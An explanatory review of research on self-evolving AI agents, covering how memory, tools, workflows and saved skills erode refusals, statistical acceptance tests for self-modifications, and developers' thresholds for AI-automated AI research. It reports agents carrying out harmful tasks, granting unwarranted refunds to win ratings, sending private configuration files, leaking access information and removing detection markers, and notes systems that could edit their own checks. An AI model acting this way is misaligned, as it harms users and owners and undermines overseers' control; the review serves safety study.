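An agent can lose as much caution without any training. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work on 50 software problems in three rounds and store the strategies it had learned. Its 480-billion-parameter model was much larger than those in the self-training experiments. Before the three rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of the RedCode requests. With the stored strategies in its instructions, it refused 54.4%. Attacks succeeded in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

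An agent can also learn from its memory to please people in ways that harm them or its owner. In 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the researchers gave seven models a history of past actions and the feedback on them. None of the models acted unsafely without the histories, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average. In one medical case, when a user had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the result shows how readily models follow a misleading pattern, but not how often such patterns arise in use.

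In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the misleading pattern arose without such help. The researchers gave the agent ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with high ratings.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined memory in more detail. They kept the weights of seven models fixed and let the agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, 812 on websites and 269 in a simulated home. They then measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions on three benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks for web-browsing agents, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657, and SafeAgentBench has 269 hazardous household instructions.

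| Harmful tasks carried out, before → after (%) | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
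| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 rates rose. Some of the increases are small, such as Claude's on BrowserART, which amounts to six tasks. But if stored experience made no difference, about half of the rates would probably have fallen.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to the agents' stored records of completed tasks, which describe how to get things done but rarely show when to decline. One of their example prompts contains harmless advice from earlier tasks, such as finding an object before trying to use it and staying focused on the main goal. The new instruction is to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on.

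To check whether the longer prompt was the cause, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The agents in this experiment kept adding to their memory as they worked. GPT-4o originally carried out 37% of the BrowserART tasks, compared with 51% with the stored experience and 38% with the extra instructions. Agents also became less safe when they looked up more memories at a time.

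Lost caution explains only part of the increase. Three annotators examined cases in which an agent's response changed from safe to unsafe. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. In those cases, the agent had previously been safe only because its plan didn't work. This may also be why the smallest model started with the best household score and Claude with the worst. An agent that has become competent enough to do damage is still more dangerous than before, but making it more cautious is a different task from restoring caution it has lost.

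In practice, an agent's memory would also include requests it had refused. When Zhao and colleagues added such refusals to agents' memories, the agents carried out fewer harmful tasks but also completed fewer harmless ones. A rule that limits only harmful behaviour could therefore encourage developers to fill an agent's memory with refusals until the agent is of little use.

### Insecure tools and careless workflows

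Shao and colleagues tested the safety of tools that agents write and reuse by giving agents pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might first write a program that unpacks an archive into a folder, then use it on an archive designed to place files outside that folder. Across 25 such pairs, agents built on eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In just over half of these failures the tool was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

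The main results don't include agents that attempted the second task without a stored tool. The 65.5% figure therefore shows that the tools agents make for themselves are often unsafe to use, but it doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from reusing them.

The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 altered projects. But the researchers had told the agents to read mainly the project's description and to use the code only for reference, which made the malicious code easy to miss. When asked to judge whether a project was safe, the same model refused 69%.

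In the workflow experiment, a system rearranged its own steps over 20 rounds to do better on programming problems. In the resulting workflow, which looked harmless, the model wrote three answers and a further step combined them or chose the best. But refusals of RedCode requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which put refusals at a disadvantage because they contain no code.

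If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. Real answers to the same request are not independent, so this is only a rough explanation of the effect. But a developer who tested the model alone could find that it refused about a third of the requests and get no warning of how the complete agent would behave.

### How much safety the remedies restored

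Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies. They gave a self-trained model more safety training, told the coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules, and, in the final step of the workflow, added an instruction to consider safety.

| Part that changed | Measure | Before | After self-change | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7B general model) | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
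| Memory (480B coding model) | Refusals on RedCode | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow (72B general model) | Refusals on RedCode | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Safety training recovered the largest share of the lost safety, but the loss it had to reverse was small. Adding warnings to the instructions did not reverse most of the loss caused by changes to memory and workflow, perhaps because the stored strategies or the selection step remained in place.

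Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, got better results by editing the agent's saved "skills", which are written procedures it keeps for later tasks. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to another server, and to save this as the standard method. In a later session, a user asks only for the standard setup, and the agent follows its saved procedure and sends the files again.

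All 21 tested combinations of agents and learning methods saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. In the remedy, one component reviews each new skill and another deletes or narrows the unsafe passages, without adding anything. The remedy also withdraws skills that it has linked to harm. In tests on one of the agents, it reduced the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4%. The agent became less useful in those sessions, but a variant that first tried out repaired skills on harmless tasks avoided most of that loss.

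The experiment deliberately exposed agents to malicious tasks, so its conditions were harsher than in ordinary practice. All the agents ran on the same model. It is uncertain whether the remedy would work as well against the bias towards action that Zhao and colleagues found, because each saved item in that case is harmless and a reviewer would have nothing obvious to delete.

Most of these studies use language models to judge whether an agent behaved safely. Mao and colleagues checked one such judge against three people on 450 runs. It agreed with the majority 93.6% of the time, about as often as two of the people agreed with each other. Errors of this size could not explain a 45-percentage-point fall in refusals, but they make the remaining 4% of harm less certain.

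### Failures in newer models

Many of the models in these experiments were small or already dated by 2026. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used the more recent Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Each agent worked as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. It could change one part of itself, either its operating instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills. The researchers compared each agent with an otherwise identical one that could not change itself.

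The self-evolving agents completed more tasks than the fixed agents in all but one comparison. They also had safety failures in every comparison, while the fixed agents stayed safe. In one example, a change that had helped with an earlier task led an agent to disclose access information that the recipient didn't need.

This shows that newer models can fail in the same way, but not how often they would, because Das and colleagues were looking for failures. They selected tests that the fixed agent had passed, then revised them up to five times to find ones that the self-evolving agent would fail. Kimi K2.5 also judged all three models, including itself.

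Das and colleagues address an objection to the earlier research, that average scores before and after a change can't show whether a particular failure came from that change or from chance. They compared paired agents and traced each failure to a saved change, so they could make a stronger case that self-evolution was the cause. They also found that monitoring the agents' written reasoning could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

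### What a safety score applies to

The 480-billion-parameter coding agent had the same weights when it refused 99.4% of malicious requests as when it refused 54.4%. A certificate that identified only the model would have covered both states. To be useful, a safety score for such an agent needs a date and a record of the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow at the time.

A rule that watches only training, such as the European Commission's one-third rule for modified models, would miss this change completely.

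Deciding how often to repeat the test is harder. The customer-service agent became unsafe within ten rounds, so a monthly test could miss the change for weeks. Frequent tests have to be short, but short tests provide only weak evidence of safety. Safe answers to all ten queries would show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent's unsafe rate was below 26%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 queries, all answered safely. An agent that handled 50 customers a day and took the 300-query test after each one would have to answer 15,000 test queries daily.

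A developer could instead hold back new memories and test them together once a day. The agent would not change between tests, so it would learn more slowly. Daily testing would not suit agents that change in the middle of a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, that modifies its own tools while repairing software.

### Separating learning from permission

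Some developers' risk assessments have begun to cover these changes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, includes experiments on misevolution through memory and tools. Shao and colleagues offer a checklist for companies that deploy self-evolving agents. It includes running the agent's code in isolation, testing each changed part before use, keeping a log that nobody can alter, and being able to restore an earlier version known to be safe. They describe such measures as necessary but not sufficient.

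*Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026) develops similar ideas into a procedure. An agent may propose a change, but a separate system tests it, checks it against fixed rules and authorises it according to the risk. The change first applies to only some tasks, and the operator keeps or reverses it depending on the results. The audit record includes the previous version, the evidence that prompted the change and who authorised it. After a major change, the agent needs a new certification. This review is weak evidence of what works, because it has not been peer reviewed and describes itself as a draft that still needs a proper literature search.

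Its central proposal is nevertheless sensible: an agent that learns a new skill should not automatically gain permission to use it on real systems. Permissions, logs and rules would be kept where the agent cannot edit them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this would have meant putting the detection markers where the agents could not remove them.

However, separate permissions do little to stop an agent from misusing powers it already has. The customer-service agent was allowed to give refunds from the start, and it learned to give them for bad reasons. Its owner could limit the size of each refund or require approval for large ones, but would still need to notice that small refunds had become too common.

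The owner could then restore both the agent's earlier code and its earlier memory. Going back to round 50 would remove the lesson about refunds, but also everything useful the agent had learned since. Deleting only the harmful memory would preserve more, provided the owner could find it and the agent had not already used it to write other memories.

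## Statistical tests for accepting one change after another

An agent that keeps proposing changes to itself needs an acceptance test, a rule for deciding from test results which changes to keep. The simplest rule is to keep a change whenever the score goes up. Stricter rules also require that the gain is statistically significant, or that nothing else has become much worse. But a rule that works well for one change can fail over a long series. Losses too small for the test to reject can add up, and if the agent proposes enough useless changes, some will pass by luck.

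### Small losses that add up

Bio-creep is possible whenever each update may be slightly worse than the last, and the FDA tries to prevent it by having manufacturers compare each new version with the original as well as the latest. A rule that allowed no loss at all would prevent it too, but would block useful trade-offs, such as detecting many more cases at the cost of a few more false alarms. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for rules that allow small losses without letting them accumulate. They simulated programs with two measures: sensitivity, the share of sick people a program detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The rules they compared included these:

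- Test each update against the latest approved version.
- Test each update against the original version.
- Test each update against every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods to 0.2.

In one simulation, the maker kept submitting updates that made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. When each update only had to match the latest version, about nine passed, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. Under the other two rules, both measures stayed at about 78%.

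Comparing each update with the original program worked badly in another simulation, where the updates first improved steadily and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original program scored just under 70% on both measures. Once the approved version had reached 80%, an update that scored 72% still passed because it was better than the original. On average, 42 updates passed under this rule and the program ended at about 75%, compared with about 80% under both of the other rules.

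Comparing with the original therefore sets a floor, but it doesn't protect later gains. The FDA's double comparison has a milder form of the same gap. If a manufacturer improved an alarm's sensitivity from 90% to 96%, a series of small losses could reduce it to 87% without any version being more than 3 points worse than the original or the version before it. Comparing each update with every approved version would prevent this, because later updates would still have to be within 3 points of the 96% version.

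Strict rules also delay good updates. In a third simulation, the maker retrained the program on a growing set of data, so most updates were improvements. Sensitivity averaged 92% over the whole period when the maker released every update untested, but only 83% under the rule that compared each update with all earlier versions. Sensitivity ended at about 95% in both cases, but patients spent longer with less sensitive versions under the stricter rule.

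### Useless changes that pass by luck

A test "at the 5% level" accepts a useless change no more than 5% of the time. If an agent proposes 50 useless changes and tests each one independently at this level, the chance that it rejects them all is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

The chance of at least one false acceptance is therefore 92%, and on average two or three useless changes will pass.

The developer could divide the 5% by 50 and test each change at the 0.1% level. The chance of any false acceptance would then be at most 5%, because the chances for the separate tests can't add up to more than that. But this requires knowing in advance how many changes the agent will propose. An error budget that shrinks with each test avoids the problem. If δ is the total risk that the developer will accept, test number *k* could use the level

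α*ₖ* = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

The first test then gets half the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than the whole budget, however long the series continues.

Later changes need stronger evidence. With a total of 5%, the tenth test has a level of only 0.045%. Feng and colleagues softened this with two rules. One limits bad approvals to 0.2 per 15 periods and returns the budget for a test once that test is more than 15 periods old. The other adds to the budget whenever a new version proves strictly better than the best one so far. They still concluded that neither rule could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. As one possible answer, they suggested that experts examine the program thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

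### Evidence as a bet

Even in a single test, a useless change gets many chances to pass by luck if a developer checks the result after every problem and stops as soon as it looks significant. An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

One way to calculate an e-value is to treat the test as a bet on the new version of an agent. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the developer ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes half of it on the new version each time the two disagree. The money grows by half if only the new version is right and shrinks by half if only the old one is. After *w* wins and *l* losses, the e-value is

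*E* = 1.5^*w* × 0.5^*l*

If the change is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 and the game is fair. A player who starts a fair game with one unit has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the chance were higher, players could make a profit on average by playing until they reached 20. A developer who accepts a change when *E* reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting a useless one, even if they check *E* after every problem.

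If the new version wins nine disagreements and loses one, the e-value is 38.4 × 0.5 = 19.2, which is just too low. One more win raises it to 28.8, and the developer accepts the change.

The developer combines this test with a shrinking budget by requiring *E* to reach 1/α*ₖ*. The requirements for a total risk of 5% are as follows.

| Test number | Level | Required e-value | Wins needed without a loss |
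|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.002% | 51,000 | 27 |

For a change that wins every time, the fiftieth test is less than three times as long as the first. Modest improvements are much harder to confirm. If the new version wins six of every ten disagreements, each ten multiply the bettor's money by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.71, so the money gradually disappears even though the change is a real improvement. Staking a fifth of the money each time would multiply it by 1.22 instead, and the e-value would typically reach 20 after about 150 disagreements. But the developer has to choose each stake before seeing its result, usually without knowing how large the improvement is.

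### From the Gödel machine to a statistical test

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now is better than carrying on as before, which includes searching for other proofs. The proofs can involve probabilities, so the design can still apply in an uncertain world. In practice, it is hard to model a complex learning system well enough to prove anything useful about a change to it.

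*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test. The system freezes the current and proposed versions, sets aside a share of a shrinking error budget, and collects new comparisons between the two. It adopts the proposal only if the evidence meets the threshold set by that share. Rejected and interrupted attempts also use up their share, so the system can't keep restarting a test until the proposal passes. If the total budget is 5%, the chance that the system *ever* adopts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. This claim is weaker than Schmidhuber's because it covers one chosen score, not everything the system will do afterwards. It also requires that the system be unable to change the test, the data or the record of the budget.

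Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a simple program that estimates the area under a curve, for which they could calculate exactly how good every setting was. In each of 2,000 runs, the system proposed 40 changes to one setting. When it kept every change that did better on eight sampled tasks, it adopted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With the statistical test, it adopted none and its final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at a flat 5% level also prevented harmful changes, with slightly fewer comparisons. When the researchers required more accurate answers from the program, the simple rule adopted no harmful changes either, so the tests only added comparisons.

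The two kinds of budget did differ in a set of artificial trials, where between 3.4% and 4% of runs included at least one useless change at the flat 5% level, compared with 0.2% or less under the shrinking budget. But almost all the extra errors were changes that had no effect, and the system with the shrinking budget finished with lower scores in all four settings because it rejected more good changes. A modest improvement had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance by the tenth test under a shrinking budget. Wu and colleagues also show that a system with a shrinking budget will eventually stop accepting changes if there is a fixed limit to how strong the evidence from any one test can be.

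In another test, an image classifier proposed changes to its own training. On 25,000 samples, the version with the first change was right where the old version was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times. The system adopted the change, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second change had looked 0.4 points better during development, but the new version was right where the current one was wrong only 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the system rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure runs, but they are too few to estimate how often it makes the wrong choice.

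The 2025 version of the paper relied on longer training runs. A 2026 revision treats those runs as exploratory because the recorded evidence doesn't support all the acceptances. One gain, originally reported as 5.5 points against a different baseline, is 1.5 points in the matched comparison.

### Language-model agents

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied the betting test described above, with the same stake and threshold, to small language-model agents that edit their own instructions. It compared them with an agent that keeps any edit that raises its score on the same 40 arithmetic problems, which is close to what most self-improving agents do.

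In one experiment, the agents started with a harmful instruction, so exactly one large improvement was available. The agents with the simple rule accepted about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% were not improvements. With the betting test, the agents removed the harmful instruction in all five runs and changed nothing else. For the larger of two models, accuracy rose by 74 points on average with the betting test and by 54 with the simple rule, which sometimes accepted a damaging edit. Five runs are too few to be sure of that gap. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of problems did as well as the betting test.

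In another experiment, no large improvement was available, but the agents' answers varied at random. With the simple rule, they accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these were not improvements. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With the betting test, agents accepted fewer than one edit per run and kept their original accuracy.

The betting test also missed some gains. When the original harmful instruction was milder, agents with the test gained 14 points, compared with 18 for agents with the simple rule.

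The 5% guarantee applies to each edit, not to the whole run, so 50 useless edits could still produce two or three false acceptances. ZayxShawn tried a correction for the whole run but found it too strict, because at one setting the agent missed the only real improvement. The agents also used the same 40 problems in every round. Later edits that build on earlier results may suit those particular problems, which would make the bet unfair. The experiments suggest that this did little damage, but damage remains mathematically possible.

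Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, offer a compromise between a guarantee for each edit and a guarantee against any error. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected *share* of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad. Suppose the limit is 10% and the agent will propose ten changes. The first test has a significance level of 1%. If the agent accepts the first three changes, the level for the fourth test rises to 4%, because one bad change among four is a smaller share than one out of one. An agent that finds many good changes therefore doesn't use up its error budget. A language model also judges in advance which proposals look promising and gives them more of that budget. If it judges badly, the agent may miss improvements, but the limit still holds.

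In tests with two models on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, 45.6% of the changes accepted under the simple rule were not improvements, compared with 2.8% with TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the methods compared, at 24.8 points. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5 points under the simple rule and 0.05 points with TRUST.

TRUST compares each change with the current version and counts it as unacceptable only if the loss in performance reaches a chosen tolerance. With any tolerance above zero, its guarantee permits bio-creep, in which small losses add up over many changes. The experiments showed little sign of this, but they didn't test a developer or an agent that deliberately submits slightly worse versions. The guarantee also assumes a limit on how much reusing test problems can inflate a new version's score. The developer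 can correct for this inflation, but has to choose the size of the correction.

### Certificates for a whole agent

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, goes further and combines several such methods in one agent. The main model stays frozen. Separate controllers adjust the agent's strategy, assign credit for successes, edit its program and add to its library of tools, and each decision produces a record of the evidence and the error budget used. ("Anytime-valid" means that the test allows for repeated looks, as e-values do.)

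Each controller relies on a guarantee from earlier mathematics, which assumes that the data, the tests and the available options come from outside the system. A self-evolving agent produces some of these itself. Sengupta says that whether the guarantees still hold in this setting is an open conjecture, and offers no proof that the combination is safe. If an assumption fails, the agent might still be safe, but the guarantee would no longer be a reason to believe it.

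The reported results do little to settle this. On 52 real software faults, the full system solved 28 with one model and 34 with another, compared with 24 and 29 without the new methods. These were single runs, so chance could explain some of the difference. The statistical test for changes to the agent's own program was switched off because it took too long. The gains are therefore evidence for the system's ways of searching for and repairing solutions, but not for its certificates.

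### Limits on what the system can become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a system that modifies itself can still learn reliably from data. In one of their examples, a program separates two kinds of data points with a polynomial curve. If the program may keep making the curve more complex, it can eventually separate any set of training points perfectly, even if their labels are random. A perfect score on the training data then doesn't show how well the program will do on new data, although each increase in complexity seemed to improve it.

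Statisticians measure the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps the standard guarantee of learning, for any source of data, if and only if the VC dimension of the family of models it could reach stays below some fixed limit. That family has to include every model the system's rules could lead it to, not just the one it ends up with.

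One proposed acceptance test has two conditions. A new model must beat the old one by a set margin on validation data, and it must belong to a family whose flexibility the developer capped before seeing those data. The system can then use the same validation data repeatedly. Each accepted change reduces the true error by a minimum amount, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 20%, the lowest possible error is 5% and each change must reduce it by at least one percentage point, the system can accept at most 15 changes.

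The margin may be too large to be practical. It depends on a measurement error of roughly

√(*K* / *n*)

where *K* is the cap on the VC dimension and *n* is the number of validation examples. With a cap of 100 and 10,000 examples, this is about 10 percentage points, leaving aside a constant factor, and a new model must win by more than twice that. Modern neural networks are far more flexible than this cap would allow.

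Tests based on e-values can still be useful for an agent that can write any program, even though such an agent has no obvious cap on its flexibility. A developer who freezes a new version and tests it on fresh data can measure that version, however many others the agent might have produced. The cap matters when the system reuses data, or when people rely on the system to learn well without checking each result. Wang and colleagues add that a system able to edit its own acceptance test could remove the cap, so the test has to be fixed or have a similar guard.

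Another limit applies to agents that already perform well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule under which an agent's gains on tasks it used to fail must outweigh the possible losses on tasks it used to complete. Suppose the rule tolerates a loss of 3% on completed tasks and the measurements may be wrong by 2 points in total. If an agent succeeds 96% of the time, a change has to gain about 4.9 points on failed tasks to be sure of an overall improvement. Only 4 points are available, so even a change that fixes every failure and does no harm cannot pass. Measuring each change's actual losses, instead of assuming the worst, allows changes to pass at higher success rates. But near a perfect score, the remaining gains are small and can take more and more tests to confirm.

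### An acceptance test in a credit agent

Akhtyamov's simulated credit program, which flags borrowers with suspicious owners, applies some of these ideas to a regulated task. The design allows changes to the agent's written instructions, how it calls its tools and the checks it combines, but never to its model's weights, so a supervisor can read each change as a difference between two texts. Every proposal goes into a log before the agent adopts it, and each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so nobody can delete or reorder entries unnoticed.

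The simulation changed the rule for flagging borrowers by raising the minimum ownership stake above 25%, no longer counting some kinds of warning, or applying the 25% minimum to a person's effective stake through a chain of companies. For example, someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of the borrower has an effective stake of 20%. Each change made the old program flag too many borrowers.

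To pass the acceptance test, an edit had to reduce the type of error it was meant to fix. If it corrected *b* cases and spoiled *c* out of *n*, the gain was

(*b* − *c*) / *n*

and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above zero. The edit also had to leave at least 99.5% of the previously correct answers unchanged.

One rejected edit shows why both conditions were necessary. The program proposed to stop treating a formal designation, the most serious kind of warning, as grounds for a flag. In 4,561 cases that deserved no flag, this removed 287 false alarms and added four, a clear gain of 6.2 points. But it also made 864 of 6,696 previously correct answers wrong, mostly because the program cleared owners it should have flagged.

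Over 90 runs, the program proposed 7,449 edits and adopted 144, none of which increased the error on a separate half of the historical cases. This is a weak check, since the two halves came from the same source and the same rule supplied the correct answers for both. Without the test, the program adopted any edit that reduced the errors reviewers could see. It accepted 550 of 5,353 proposals, and 309 of the accepted edits made it worse. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of suspicious borrowers.

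In the case where untested edits led the program to miss most suspicious borrowers, its false alarm rate fell from 36.9% to 2%, just as it did with the acceptance test. A bank that tracked only false alarms might therefore not have noticed the problem.

The test worked only because someone had relabelled the old cases under the new rule. With the old labels, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exact correction 470 times, because those labels count a program that follows the new rule as wrong. Akhtyamov therefore proposes that compliance staff write each new rule as a short program that relabels the cases automatically. People would still decide what the rule is, and the agent would work out how to follow it. If they encode the rule wrongly, the agent will adapt to the mistake and the test will accept the change.

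Akhtyamov also matches the log to the EU AI Act's duty to keep records. But the design doesn't check for discrimination, because the simulated borrowers have no characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. An edit that reduced false alarms overall could pass even if it flagged one group more often.

### What the score leaves out

None of the tests in this section can detect harm to behavior they don't measure. A coding agent's stored strategies might raise its score on programming problems while making it less likely to refuse malicious requests, as happened in the misevolution experiments. If the acceptance test includes only programming problems, such a change can pass with a very large e-value. Better statistics would make the developer more certain that programming improved, but wouldn't reveal the drop in refusals.

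A developer can add tests for refusals, privacy or fairness. Requiring a change to pass all of them doesn't increase the risk of a false acceptance, but it makes good changes less likely to be accepted. If a good change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only about a third of the time. Someone also has to think of each test and collect separate data for it.

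The data must also resemble the data the system will receive later. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods for a series of tests control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. In their last simulation, Feng and colleagues submitted updates that were worse on average but better at certain times. The rule that compares each update with all earlier versions worked well while conditions were stable. When the better version kept changing, the program's specificity averaged 69%, compared with 71% without any updates.

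These methods work well for arithmetic problems, which don't change when an agent gets better at them, but customers can change their behavior in response to an agent. If word spreads that a new version of a customer-service agent gives refunds more readily, more people will ask for refunds they aren't due. A developer who tested that version on last month's conversations would have seen few such requests, because the old version gave people little reason to make them.

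## Developers' thresholds for AI that improves AI

A company that uses its current AI models to build the next ones is also a system that changes itself, although people remain part of it. A model might write training software or suggest a better method, so that its successor is finished sooner or is more capable. It doesn't have to edit its own code, as some of the agents in the misevolution experiments did. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set capability thresholds for this process. Part of each threshold concerns how fast models improve, whereas most capability thresholds concern what one finished model can do.

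Developers watch the speed of AI progress because safeguards take time. Suppose a company needs six months to test a new generation of models and build protections against its misuse. That is soon enough if a generation arrives once a year, but if one arrives every ten weeks, two more will appear before the company has finished with the first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that oversight could then fail to identify new risks, including risks to human control of the AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that faster AI research could very quickly bring on all the other dangers the policy covers, such as help with making biological weapons.

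### The definitions at the end of 2026

OpenAI has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and that pace is sustainable for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its model o1 to o3, shortened to four weeks.

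Anthropic would reach its one threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
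| OpenAI, High | Help that a model gives researchers | Those researchers in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the speed | Progress in 2024 | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Replacement of all researchers, or progress at twice the speed | Progress without significant help from AI | Security projects, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments and public reports |

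Each company takes its own measurements. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders makes recommendations, executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the risk assessment and then send it to the board and to a trust that helps govern the company.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers machine-learning research, through "critical capability levels" and, where relevant, "tracked capability levels". According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company added the tracked levels in April 2026 and merged research automation with misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The two risks are closely related because an AI system that does the research could also influence how the company trains and tests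 its successors. The analysis also finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

The three documents change often. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

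The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold condition would take effect too late. At five times the 2024 speed, six months bring as much progress as two and a half years did before. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a "generational" improvement or saying how many months count as "several". It notes that Anthropic uses a factor of two instead of five, but the two factors aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's baseline can rise over time while OpenAI's stays at 2024, and only OpenAI promises to halt development at its threshold.

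### Why attribution decides the twofold test

Anthropic explains "double the rate" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computation as before and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain is much less than double, because

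ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3

An invented capability index, on which gains can be added together, makes the attribution easier to follow. Two hypothetical companies each gained 10 points a year before AI contributed much to their research, and each has now gained 20 points in a year.

| Source of this year's points | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at the old pace | 10 | 10 |
| More computing power | 2 | 7 |
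| More staff | 2 | 2 |
| Automated research | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

Company A has probably crossed the threshold and Company B has not, but an outsider who saw only the index could not tell them apart.

The companies couldn't fill in this table with much confidence either. Suppose that extra computing power alone would have raised the year's gain from 10 to 14 points, and that automated research alone would have done the same. Together they raise it to 20, because automated researchers need computers for their experiments. Removing the automation would then lower the gain by 6 points, but adding it without the extra computers would have raised the gain by only 4, so automation's share of the 10 extra points is either 60% or 40%, depending on the calculation.

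Under Anthropic's wording, it need only be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, so the company couldn't easily avoid the threshold by pointing out that computing power also contributed. But the wording sets no number for either phrase, and Anthropic interprets both.

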